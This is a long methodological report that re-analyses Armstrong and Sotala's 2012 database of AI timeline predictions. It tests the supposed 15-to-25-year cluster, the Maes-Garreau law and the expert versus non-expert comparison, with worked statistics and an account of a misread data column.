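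That would be a respectable score, but the ten disputed entries would be more useful because they would show which phrases the rules leave unclear, probably including "within thirty years." A second coder might also catch plain mistakes, such as the misread expertise column. Agreement would not prove the dates right, since both coders could be following the same bad rule. Researchers could therefore run each test twice, reading every "within" first as a range and then as a deadline, and see whether the result changes.

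## Testing for a cluster at fifteen to twenty-five years

Using Armstrong's median estimates, Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of their 95 timeline predictions, or 36 per cent, were for sixteen to twenty-five years ahead. This was the most common answer, but almost two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, including twelve that were for more than 75 years ahead. When Armstrong excluded those twelve in *AI timeline predictions*, about 40 per cent of the rest fell within the range, and half fell between fifteen and thirty years ahead.

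Taken literally, "always" is wrong, since most predictions fall outside the band of fifteen to twenty-five years. Armstrong and colleagues calculated that the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding those beyond 2100. The predictions could still cluster in the band if it holds more of them than the overall shape of the distribution would suggest.

Of the 34 predictions, 21 were among the 62 that the paper called expert and 13 were among the 33 that it called non-expert, a split that rests on the misread column. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer the 15-to-25-year range. Two years later, Armstrong and colleagues described the same data as showing "a strong tendency". An appendix to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites their article for a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon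 bias" in early expert surveys.

No new data justified the stronger wording. The 2012 database is not a survey, and actual surveys fit the description poorly. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, surveys since 2005 commonly have medians of twenty to forty years, and Michie's much earlier survey had a median of fifty years.

### How Armstrong chose the band

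The paper's abstract gives the band as 15 to 25 years, but its counts use 16 to 25, so any comparison should use a band of ten years, not eleven. Leaving out 15, a popular round number, can only lower the count, so Armstrong and Sotala did not exaggerate their result this way.

A bigger problem is that Armstrong found the range of 15 to 25 years in the same data that the paper then used as evidence for it. In his August 2012 post, he set out to check a stereotype of twenty to thirty years. After plotting the histogram, he wrote that the data did not quite support that range but would support 15 to 25 years. The paper presents 15 to 25 years as one of two folk theorems to test and does not mention the original range.

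Any histogram of 95 predictions has a tallest stretch, so a band chosen after seeing the data will nearly always contain a cluster. In Armstrong's defence, the band is centred on twenty, the number in the popular saying, so someone who had never seen the data might have chosen it too. But they might equally have chosen 18 to 22 or 10 to 30. One reader of the post said that thirty years had already seemed too long, because forecasters only need to wait until people forget, but this reader had also seen the chart before commenting. The best remedy would be to fix the band at 16 to 25 years and count how many of a new set of predictions fall within it.

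### What a smooth spread would look like

To judge whether 36 per cent is a lot, we need to know what share would fall in the band if nothing drew forecasters to it. Armstrong and Sotala gave no such figure. When a reader brought up formal statistical tests, Armstrong replied that with so little data and so many possible biases, a test would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty". That worry is reasonable for a precise significance level, but a rough comparison is still better than none. The remaining figures in this comparison are this report's own arithmetic.

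If the 95 predictions were independent, the standard error of the share would be √(0.36 × 0.64 / 95), or about 4.9 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 36 per cent gives a range of about 26 to 46 per cent. The count would then be compatible with a smooth spread of opinion that put 30 per cent of predictions in the band, but not with one that put 15 per cent there.

The smooth spread should be lopsided, because people can predict that AI will arrive centuries from now but not that it will arrive before today. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year by which respondents gave AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few very late answers pulled it up and no equally early answers were possible.

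A log-normal curve has this shape. It describes waits whose logarithms follow an ordinary bell curve, and it depends on two numbers, the median wait and the standard deviation of the logarithm. AI Impacts found a median wait of thirty years in its version of the collection. With that median and a log standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of predictions fall between 11 and 82 years. The share between fifteen and twenty-five years is

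Φ(ln(25/30)) − Φ(ln(15/30)) = 0.428 − 0.244 = 0.184,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This curve therefore puts about 18 per cent of predictions in the band, half of what Armstrong and Sotala found.

The thirty-year median is uncertain because it comes from minPY dates, which tend to be later than Armstrong's estimates, and the log standard deviation of 1 is an assumption. The table shows how the results change with different values. Its last column gives a second check, since a good curve should also match the twelve predictions beyond 75 years.

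| Median wait | Log standard deviation | Share at 16–25 years | Share beyond 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 25 years | 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 30 years | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 30 years | 0.75 | 23% | 11% |
| 25 years | 0.75 | 25% | 7% |
| 25 years | 0.5 | 35% | 1% |
| Actual predictions | – | 36% | 13% |

The result depends heavily on the curve's width and little on its median. With a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the curve nearly matches the peak without any special preference for twenty years, but it puts only about one of the 95 predictions beyond 75 years, where the database has twelve. The curves that come within about five percentage points of the actual share of distant predictions put 18 to 23 per cent of all predictions in the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year band, or 17 to 22 predictions, compared with 34 in the database.

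Müller and Bostrom's survey also suggests a wide curve. A log-normal curve with the median and mean of the answers has a log standard deviation of about 1.3 and puts only 15 per cent of answers between fifteen and twenty-five years. Respondents could name any year up to 5000, so a few extreme answers may have made the curve too wide.

The comparison assumes that all the forecasters belong to one population. Suppose instead that there are two camps, with twelve people who expect AI in the distant future and 83 who expect it sooner. If the waits in the larger camp follow a log-normal curve with a median of 22 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about 31 of them fall between fifteen and twenty-five years, close to the actual 34. Most of the larger camp would then expect AI within about thirteen to thirty-six years, and twenty would be popular only because it is near the median. The data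 therefore suggest more agreement than a single wide curve would produce, but they don't show that forecasters are drawn to the number twenty.

The comparison needs a further correction because Armstrong chose the band late. If he would have reported whichever ten years stood out, his count should be compared with the ten years that hold the most predictions anywhere on the curve. For the curve with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 1, these are roughly years five to fifteen, which hold 25 per cent of predictions, or 24 out of 95. The surplus then falls from about fifteen predictions to about ten. It should fall a little further, because in a small sample chance will usually push some ten-year stretch above the curve.

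### Forecasters who influence each other

The sampling error calculation treated each prediction as a separate piece of evidence. Armstrong defended a similar assumption in an online discussion of his paper with Sotala. His impression was that forecasters very rarely cited each other, that Kurzweil was one of the few people others quoted, and that many predictions were individual guesses. A reader replied that forecasters can influence each other without citing each other. While compiling forecasts of the 2012 American election, this reader had found that the forecasters were all reading each other's blogs and Twitter accounts, though their final predictions alone made them look independent.

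Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, gives a better reason to doubt that the forecasts are independent. He found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the later, cleaned-up collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed. Members of the same group may have read the same books or answered the same question.

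If shared influences reduce the information in the 95 predictions to that of 48 independent ones, the range for the true share widens to about 22 to 50 per cent. If they reduce it to that of about 32, the range widens to about 19 to 53 per cent, which includes the 20 per cent that a smooth curve can produce (own arithmetic). Nobody knows how large the reduction is, but a researcher could estimate it by assigning each forecaster to a group and recalculating the share with each group left out in turn. If the peak disappeared without the 1990s futurists, for example, it would reflect their predictions rather than those of forecasters in general.

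AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in around twenty years, and little evidence that a bias causes this. "Weak" seems right, because the band of fifteen to twenty-five years was chosen late and the predictions share influences.

### Round numbers and other innocent causes

People who expect AI in seventeen or twenty-three years will usually say twenty. This rounding could produce a peak even if their underlying opinions were spread smoothly. The size of the effect depends on which round numbers people use.

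If everyone rounds to the nearest ten, "twenty" covers waits of fifteen to twenty-five years. Those waits were already in the band or on its edge, so rounding barely changes the count. If people instead choose only among 10, 20, 50 and 100 years, "twenty" covers everything from fifteen to thirty-five years. The smooth curve with a median of 25 and a log standard deviation of 1 has 33 per cent of its predictions in that range (own arithmetic), so coarse rounding could produce almost the whole peak. This is realistic, since Michie's survey seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years. Armstrong also noticed a slight rise at fifty years in his histogram, as one would expect if people use such a list.

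Coarse rounding should also leave few predictions just above the band, because people who expect a wait of twenty-eight years would say "twenty". But Armstrong's percentages imply that about eight predictions are between twenty-six and thirty years, and the same smooth curve would put seven there (own arithmetic). Some of the eight may be midpoints of ranges, but their number suggests that coarse rounding is at most part of the explanation. The individual waits in the published spreadsheet would test this more directly. Rounding is a likely cause of the peak if most of the 34 predictions are exactly twenty or twenty-five years, but a less likely one if many are also eighteen, nineteen, twenty-two and twenty-three.

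Forecasters also prefer round calendar years. A reader who grouped the points on Armstrong's scatter plot found four predictions for 2200 and guessed that people chose it as a distant round number. Armstrong's own prediction of 2207, made in 2007, is not a round year but is exactly two hundred years away. The important date for the twenty-year band is 2030, which is sixteen to twenty-five years away for anyone writing between 2005 and 2014. Kurzweil's 2029 is in the band for anyone writing between 2004 and 2013. Since much of the collection dates from its last decade or so, a few popular dates could create a peak in the predicted waits even if no one was thinking in terms of "twenty years".

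A reader of the paper suggested a related explanation, that experts were converging on dates up to about 2050 and the topic had recently attracted a lot of attention. That could explain a cluster somewhat beyond twenty-five years, since even 2040 was twenty-eight years away in 2012. Shared dates explain this peak only if many recent forecasters chose years from the late 2020s to the mid-2030s. To check, a researcher could remove all predictions for 2025, 2029 and 2030 and do the same to simulated predictions from a smooth curve. Removing popular answers will always shrink a peak somewhat, so only a much larger drop in the real data would suggest that these dates helped produce it.

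Two other possible causes come from the way people collected and coded the predictions:

- Midpoint coding can pull long deadlines into the band. A researcher can test for this by counting only the predictions in which the forecaster named a single year.
- A question about twenty years would add to the peak, just as another question produced the seventy-year entries that AI Impacts (2015) found. The test is to remove predictions that answered a question with a fixed period in it, or to restore the answers of everyone who said "later" or "never".

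A researcher should run these tests together as well as separately, because each cause might account for only three or four of the surplus predictions.

### Armstrong's 2016 recount

Armstrong counted the predictions again in 2016, in a comment that Katja Grace included in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He used the AI Impacts version of the database and plotted the waits in five-year bars. This time he reported the share at 10 to 25 years, which was again 36 per cent. Another 22 per cent of predictions lay more than 75 years ahead. He saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in most groups of forecasters, but he also called the data "incredibly sparse".

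The matching figures of 36 per cent are not directly comparable, because the 2012 band was ten years wide and the 2016 band was fifteen. The 2012 band held an average of 3.6 per cent of all predictions per year of its width, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2016. The original collection must have had more than 36 per cent of its predictions between ten and twenty-five years, unless none fell between ten and fifteen. Over a band of equal width, predictions were therefore probably less concentrated in the recount.

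A smooth curve also puts more predictions in a wider band. With a median of thirty years and a log standard deviation of 1, it puts 29 per cent between ten and twenty-five years and 18 per cent between fifteen and twenty-five. The observed share therefore exceeds the curve by about seven percentage points in 2016 and eighteen in 2012. Armstrong's percentages for the separate groups fit a total of 21 predictions out of 58, which gives a range of about 24 to 49 per cent even if all 58 are independent. That range includes the curve's 29 per cent, so the recount is compatible with no cluster, although it doesn't rule one out (all own arithmetic).

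Besides using different bands, the two counts dated predictions differently. Armstrong's recount used the dates that AI Impacts labels "AI after" (minPY) instead of his own median estimates, so a prediction of AI "within forty years" could count as twenty years in 2012 but had to count as forty in 2016. The old coding created part of the peak if the forecaster expected AI in forty years, but the new coding hid part of it if the forecaster expected AI in twenty and named forty to be safe. The edited collection also had fewer repeats, so a forecaster who named 2029 in several books within ten years no longer added several entries to the band.

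A fair recount would keep the band at sixteen to twenty-five years and change one thing at a time, first the set of predictions and then the coding. The data for the first step exist, because AI Impacts has already calculated the mean and median of Armstrong's estimates for its edited collection. Widening the band would make the claim harder to test. Muehlhauser suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may put it ten to fifty years away, because less than ten seems too soon and more than fifty seems overconfident. He may well be right, but a smooth curve with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 1 puts 58 per cent of predictions in that range (own arithmetic), so finding most forecasts there would be weak evidence of how people chose them.

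## Testing whether predictors place AI at the end of their own lives

Under the Maes-Garreau law, the dates forecasters give depend on how long they expect to live. Sotala could test this because the 2012 database records the ages of many forecasters.

### From Maes's talk to Kelly's law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, known as mind uploading. In 1993 she gave a talk about this in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted their predicted dates alongside the years they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints his account, in which he says that he attended the talk and that Maes was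 his former postdoctoral student.

Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so nobody can check the plot. We don't know how many people she included or how much their ages varied. If most of them were born in the mid-1940s and expected uploading around 2015, their predicted dates would fall near their seventieth birthdays even if they had all relied on the same hardware trend.

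The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while writing *Radical Evolution*, a book about new technologies. He suggested that once any technology seems achievable, not just uploading, people tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. Kelly turned the two observations into a law and named it after Maes and Garreau. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The law states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall no later than that point.

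Kelly's wording is much weaker than what Maes reportedly saw. In the strong form of the law, people predict the technology for shortly before their own death, while the weak form only requires them to predict it for some time before their death, which could be next year or in fifty years. A thirty-year-old who expects to live to eighty and predicts AI in twenty years fits the weak form but misses the strong one by thirty years. Anyone under sixty who makes the same prediction also fits the weak form, so it can hold even if nobody thinks about death.

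Hope alone would not produce the strong form either. A forecaster who wants AI to save them should prefer a date thirty years before their death to one a year before it. The strong form also requires a reason to predict a later date, such as a sense that the technology is still very difficult, so that the forecaster settles on the last date that would be soon enough. Kelly also gave a reason unrelated to rescue. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they picture future technology in a world they might live to see.

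With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find. In half of them, it came before the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone lives to a hundred. Half is less than the "most" in his law, and AI Impacts concluded that his search seemed to support only a very weakened version of it.

In another example, Kelly gave 2040 as both the average predicted date of the singularity and the baby boomers' Maes-Garreau point. But he also put their births at about 1950 and their lifespan at about eighty years, which would put that point at 2030. A test needs a fixed life expectancy and a stated margin, because without them almost any date can count as the end of someone's life.

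### Sotala's test

Sotala set life expectancy at eighty for everyone and subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. Someone aged 45 in 2000 would expect to die in 2035, so a prediction of 2030 gives −5 and a prediction of 2050 gives +15. A negative number means the forecaster should live to see AI, and zero means AI is predicted for the year of their death.

For people who made predictions after turning eighty, Sotala set life expectancy equal to their current age, a fix he called "somewhat ugly". This gives an 85-year-old no remaining years, so a prediction of AI in three years counts as three years after the predictor's expected death. Life tables would be better, because they give the average number of years left to people who have reached a given age.

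Sotala and Armstrong reported several versions of the result, some for the weak form and others for the strong one.

| Where reported | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala's comment on the post, all predictions | AI within the forecaster's lifetime | 31 of 65 (48%) |
| Sotala's comment, one prediction per person | AI within the forecaster's lifetime | 19 of 46 (41%) |
| Armstrong's post | AI within five years of expected death | 6 of 37 (16%) |
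| Armstrong and Sotala's paper | AI within five years of expected death | 12 of 55 (22%) |

When someone had made several predictions, Sotala kept only the earliest. Comparing the first two rows shows that he dropped nineteen predictions, of which twelve, or 63 per cent, put AI within the forecaster's lifetime (own arithmetic). The share among the predictions he kept was 41 per cent. People who predict AI repeatedly therefore seem more likely to expect it within their lifetimes, although nineteen predictions from a few people are a small sample.

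Repeated predictions by the same person may also explain why the paper's figure is higher than the post's. Armstrong and Sotala say only that they kept the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, which is more than the 46 people in Sotala's reduced list. If the paper included repeats, one person could account for several of the predictions that fall near the forecaster's expected death. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would reach the expected lifespan of eighty in 2028, so every entry that gives his date of 2029 falls one year after his expected death.

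Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false in their data. They tested its strong form, in which a perfect example is a prediction that AI will arrive in the year the forecaster is expected to die. Their conclusion is reasonable for that form, since even by the paper's figures, 78 per cent of the predicted dates fall more than five years before or after the forecaster's expected death.

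### The 37 differences

In the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala listed how many years before or after each forecaster's expected death their predicted date for AI fell, so anyone can recount the results. The predictions range from 41 years before the expected death to 184 years after it. The table groups them using this report's own arithmetic.

| Predicted arrival of AI | Number of predictions |
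|---|---|
| 31 to 50 years before expected death | 3 |
| 21 to 30 years before | 3 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 1 to 10 years before | 7 |
| In the year of expected death | 2 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| 21 to 30 years after | 1 |
| 31 to 50 years after | 1 |
| More than 50 years after | 8 |

The median prediction places AI two years after the forecaster's death, but this is not strong support for the law. A median near zero only means that about as many forecasters expected AI after their death as before it. The median would also be near zero if half of them expected AI forty years before their death and the other half forty years after it.

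The number of predictions close to zero matters more. Six are within five years of it and fourteen, or 38 per cent, are within ten. Seven are in the decade before death, where nearly all of them would be if the strong form were true. Of the six within five years, which are Armstrong's hits, only one is before death, when AI would arrive just in time. Two are in the year of death, and three are two or three years after it, when AI would be too late to save the predictor.

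The predictions form a hump around the time of the predictor's death, with seven in the ten years before it and only three in the ten years before that. Sotala's impression that the numbers looked "pretty evenly distributed" is therefore not quite right. Armstrong may have noticed the same hump when he wrote that fifty-year-olds were possibly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetime, though he called the effect very weak.

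A habit of predicting AI in twenty years could produce such a hump if many forecasters were about fifty to fifty-five. A forecaster of that age who says "twenty years" gets a difference between −10 and −5, and so would seem to be placing AI near the end of their life, whatever they feel about death.

The list also contains only 37 differences, although Sotala had counted 46 people. The missing nine probably include people whose ages he did not know but who predicted AI so late that they would obviously be dead by then. He could count these people as "not within lifetime" but could not calculate a difference for them. His totals imply that between six and eight of the nine expected AI after their death, depending on how he counted the two zeros (own arithmetic). Including the nine would make the predictions look less concentrated around the time of death.

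### Choosing a life expectancy

Maes assumed a life expectancy of seventy, Sotala eighty and Kelly a hundred. Changing the life expectancy moves all the differences by the same amount, except those of the oldest forecasters, so we can estimate roughly how much the choice matters. With a life expectancy of seventy, 11 of the 37 predictions, or 30 per cent, fit the weak form by putting AI within the forecaster's lifetime. With eighty, the count is 18, or 49 per cent, if the two zeros are included, and with a hundred it is 27, or 73 per cent (own arithmetic).

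The strong form of the claim is that most forecasters predict AI for the end of their own lives. No single life expectancy makes this true of these forecasters. The most favourable one, 75 years, puts nine predictions, or 24 per cent, within five years of the forecaster's expected death (own arithmetic).

A defender of the law could reply that the lifespan that matters is the one each forecaster expects. Someone who thinks medicine will keep them alive until 120 might predict AI for the year they turn 110 and still hope to benefit. The objection is fair, since people who hope for uploading may also hope for longer lives, as Kelly did. But if we give each forecaster whatever lifespan makes the prediction fit, no prediction can count against the law. To test this version, a researcher would have to ask forecasters how long they expect to live before asking them about AI.

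### Shuffling ages and predictions

Six hits out of 37 can count for or against the law only if we know how many would occur by chance. A reader of Armstrong's post asked about the weak form: what proportion of predictions would still fall within the forecaster's lifetime if predictions and ages were paired at random? Someone replied that the data looked roughly like the result of random pairing, but cited only Sotala's list and plots. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this by pairing the data at random.

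The test randomly shuffles the predicted times to AI among the forecasters, then counts how many of the new pairs of age and time put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the shuffled data contain at least as many of these matches as the real data. If they often do, the matches in the real data are no evidence that people consider their own lifespan when predicting AI.

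A small invented example shows why this is useful. Four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 predict AI in 20, 50, 30 and 20 years. If they all live to 80, they have 50, 40, 30 and 20 years left, so the two oldest have predicted AI for the year they die. Half of the predictions seem to follow the strong law, but six of the 24 ways to pair these ages with these predictions give at least two matches, so random pairing would do at least as well a quarter of the time.

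Until someone runs the shuffle on the real ages, a rough calculation can estimate its result. Suppose the forecasters' ages average fifty with a standard deviation of twelve, which is only a guess, and the waits they predict follow a log-normal curve with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 1, whatever their age. About 15 per cent of predictions would then fall within five years of the forecaster's death, 29 per cent within ten years, and 54 per cent within the forecaster's lifetime. With a median wait of thirty years, the last figure falls to 47 per cent and the others hardly change. All these percentages are this report's own calculations.

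Chance would produce between five and six predictions within five years of death, and the post has six. In a sample the size of the paper's, chance would produce eight. The paper has twelve, but that surplus is small and may come from repeats. Within ten years of death, chance would produce ten or eleven, and Sotala's list has fourteen. The cluster of predictions around the time of death is therefore about what one would expect if people ignored their age.

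A careful shuffle would swap predictions only between people who wrote at about the same time. If early forecasters were both younger and more optimistic than later ones, for example, swapping predictions between the two groups would confuse the effect of age with the effect of when they wrote.

### The correlation between age and time to AI

AI Impacts tested the law differently, by calculating the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted times to AI in its edited version of the database. If everyone expects to live to eighty and follows the strong law exactly, a forecaster of age a gives a time to AI of

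T = 80 − a.

If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by one year, so the correlation between age and wait would be −1. It would be slightly weaker if the predictions fell a few years before or after each person's expected death. With a standard deviation of twelve years for ages and five for those differences, it would be about −0.92.

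The weak form also implies a negative correlation between people's ages and how many years away they predict human-level AI to be, because older people have fewer years left in which to place the date. If people had the ages assumed above and chose dates at random between the present and their death, the correlation would be about −0.54. The twenty-year saying implies no correlation, since everyone would give much the same answer.

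The actual correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017. Older people expected AI sooner, but the effect was practically zero. Sotala's plots had also shown that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetime. Under the strong law, the predictions of young and old should fall equally close to their expected deaths. If age has no effect on the predicted wait, younger people's predictions will more often fall within their lifetime because they have more years left.

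The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a single extreme prediction can hide a strong relation. Suppose 64 people follow the strong law exactly, with an average age of fifty and a standard deviation of twelve. If one fifty-year-old who predicts AI in a thousand years is added, the correlation weakens from −1 to about −0.10. If the added person is seventy, the correlation becomes positive, at about +0.10.

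The real collection has predictions of this kind, which is why its mean minPY is so far above its median. They would also influence an ordinary correlation, because it depends on how far each value is from the mean.

A rank correlation avoids most of this problem. It uses only the order of the ages and the order of the waits, so a thousand-year prediction counts simply as the longest wait. In the example with the extra fifty-year-old, the rank correlation is about −0.98, which correctly shows that nearly everyone follows the law. The data are public, so anyone could calculate the rank correlation for the real predictions in a few minutes. A rank correlation near zero would be much stronger evidence against the law than the −0.017 is.

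AI Impacts allows that some other effect may mask the law. For example, older researchers might have seen earlier forecasts fail and become more cautious. Their caution would lengthen their predictions while the hope of rescue shortened them, and the two could cancel out. But the strong form would still not describe what people predict, since Sotala counted the dates that miss the end of the forecaster's life, whatever the reason. Outliers do not distort his counts either, because a predicted date 184 years after the forecaster's death counts as one miss, just like a date twenty years after it.

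### Uploading compared with human-level AI

Maes studied predictions of uploading, whereas the 2012 database contains predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts argues that this difference could matter, because if people choose dates in the hope of avoiding death, the law should apply much more strongly to technologies that might save them fairly directly. Uploading and the singularity fit that description, but a machine merely as capable as a person does not seem to. The law could hold for uploading even if it fails for human-level AI.

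How much this reply explains depends on what forecasters think will happen after human-level AI. In Kelly's account, Maes's colleagues expected that the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately, so they only had to stay alive until that AI existed. A forecaster who agrees, and who also expects human-level AI to become superhuman within a few years, has almost as much reason to hope for human-level AI as for uploading, but one who expects that step to take a century does not. The database contains predictions of both human-level and superhuman AI, so the hope could be strong in some of its forecasters and absent in others.

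A researcher could sort the forecasters by whether they had written hopefully about uploading or living forever, then run Sotala's test on each group. If only the hopeful group predicted AI for the end of their lives, that would support AI Impacts' reply and suggest that mixing the groups in the full database hides the pattern. The hopeful group would probably be small, and the researcher would have to sort people without looking at their dates. For now, the evidence that the law holds for uploading consists of a plot that no longer exists and Kelly's count, which showed much less.

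AI Impacts also argues, more broadly, that if the law fails, that is evidence against wishful thinking having much influence on predictions of AI. This is true of the wish to survive, which should affect people differently depending on how long they have left. The argument is less convincing for wishes that do not depend on age, such as wanting one's field to be important or wanting to see something extraordinary. If such a wish made everyone's prediction ten years too early, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI would not change.

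## Comparing experts with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala found no difference between the dates that experts and non-experts predicted for human-level AI. The dates should differ if AI researchers know something about when it will arrive. They counted a prediction as expert if the person who made it had expertise in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and as non-expert if it came from a journalist, writer or amateur. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) put AI sixteen to twenty-five years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Charts of the time to AI looked almost identical for the two groups.

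Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from non-expert ones, and took this as a strong hint that both groups choose dates through similar psychological processes. The labels they used to separate experts from non-experts later proved wrong, but their conclusion would have been too strong even with correct labels.

### How little 95 predictions can show

The gap between the two shares is 5.5 percentage points. If the predictions are independent, its standard error is

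√(0.339 × 0.661 / 62 + 0.394 × 0.606 / 33) = 0.104,

or about ten points. Two standard errors either side of the gap give a range from 15 points fewer non-experts in the band to 26 points more. The two groups might be identical, or non-experts might choose the band much more often than experts do. A comparison of this size would miss a real difference of twenty points about half the time (own arithmetic). Finding no clear difference in so few predictions is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree.

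In their 2014 article, Armstrong and colleagues wrote more cautiously that there was "no evidence" of a difference. They reported a standard deviation of 26 years for expert dates and 27 for non-expert dates, excluding dates beyond 2100. But standard deviation measures only how widely a group's dates are spread, so the two figures would have been just as close if every non-expert had named a year two decades later. Excluding the distant dates also removed a possible difference, since three of the 62 "experts" and four of the 33 "non-experts" had named years after 2100.

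### The misread column

Grace could not remember exactly how she found the mistake. She guessed that she had wanted to see how the comparison would change without the entries AI Impacts had removed, and had looked for the expert labels in the public spreadsheet, which had no column sorting the forecasters into experts and non-experts.

Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Their headings were outside view (reasoning from similar past cases), causal model, non-causal model, philosophical argument, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatement and unclear. The 2012 paper describes the first six as methods of prediction. Grace worked out from the comments and context that "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought.

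The mistake is visible in the group sizes. The spreadsheet marks 62 predictions as "expert authority" and leaves 33 unmarked, exactly the sizes of the paper's two groups. No other column could plausibly have supplied the labels, and Sotala, who had coded the data, also thought they must have come from this one.

The table shows where the column puts different kinds of prediction.

| Who made the prediction | Relied on expert judgement alone | Relied on a model or argument |
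|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | "Expert" | "Non-expert" |
| Journalist | "Expert" | "Non-expert" |

An AI researcher who explained the forecast could thus count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. The two groups looked alike partly because Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good and Moravec each appear at least once in both, although their entries make up only a little over a tenth of the data. Grace also noticed the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter and the roboticist Kevin Warwick among the "non-experts", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach among the "experts".

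She thought that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, and that another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. The effect of such errors is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction a of the "experts" are really non-experts, and a fraction b of the "non-experts" are really experts. If the misplaced predictions are typical of their true groups, a true gap of d between the groups appears as

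d × (1 − a − b).

If three of the 62 "experts" and seven of the 33 "non-experts" are mislabeled, a true gap of twenty points would appear as about fifteen, which is smaller but still visible. If a fifth of the "experts" and half of the "non-experts" are mislabeled, the same gap would appear as only six points (own arithmetic). Either case is possible, because Grace had not checked everyone's background carefully and did not have time to repeat the analysis with correct labels.

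The paper compared predictions that rested on expert judgement alone with predictions that rested on something else, and it found little difference. Grace did not find this surprising. Whether forecasters mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random, and Kurzweil's date hardly changes when he does not mention the hardware trend behind it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether giving reasons improves a forecast, and even weaker evidence about whether AI researchers know more than journalists.

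### The authors' responses

Both authors accepted the correction. Armstrong sent Grace a new chart that could replace the faulty ones. Sotala explained that he had coded the data one way but that, because of a "communication error", it had been read another way. But he objected to readers who thought the mistake overturned the paper's broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting AI timelines. He pointed out that experts still disagreed widely, that many past predictions had failed, and that psychological research gave reasons to expect poor judgement on such a task.

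He was right that the disagreement does not depend on the misread column. The dates predicted by those whom AI Impacts later classified as AI researchers still differ by decades. Most individual experts must therefore be wrong by a wide margin, but their typical date could still be more accurate than the typical journalist's.

Someone who starts from the 2014 journal article could easily miss the error, because the corrections are harder to find than the claim. The article and a 2015 reprint of the original paper both came out before Grace's post, so only a separate notice could correct them, and neither seems to have received one. A catalogue entry for the reprint still carries Armstrong and Sotala's original abstract, which includes the word "indistinguishable". In *Academic Papers*, on his website, Sotala warns that one conclusion of the 2012 paper is flawed, but he puts no such warning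 beside the 2014 article, which repeats that conclusion.

### Predictions by profession

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters in its edited collection into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, based on their apparent research areas and activities. The first two columns of figures below come from AI Impacts and cover predictions since 2000. The last two come from the analysis Armstrong sent to Grace, which seems to cover all years. Both analyses use minPY, the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not.

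| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY | 10–25 years away | Over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |

The counts in brackets are inferred, because Armstrong gave only percentages. They are the smallest whole numbers that fit both percentages in each row, and their totals also match his overall shares of 36 and 22 per cent. The group sizes they imply differ by at most one from the sizes AI Impacts gives for all years combined.

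These groups look different, as Grace noted when she offered them as the best available replacement for the 2012 comparison. The difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers matters most, since both groups have technical knowledge of the field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, and of at least about sixty years between the least optimistic.

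This gap is also uncertain because the numbers are small. In Armstrong's shares it is 27 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17. If profession made no difference, a random draw of 13 of the 35 researchers' predictions would include seven or more from the 10-to-25-year band about 11 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). The gap is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

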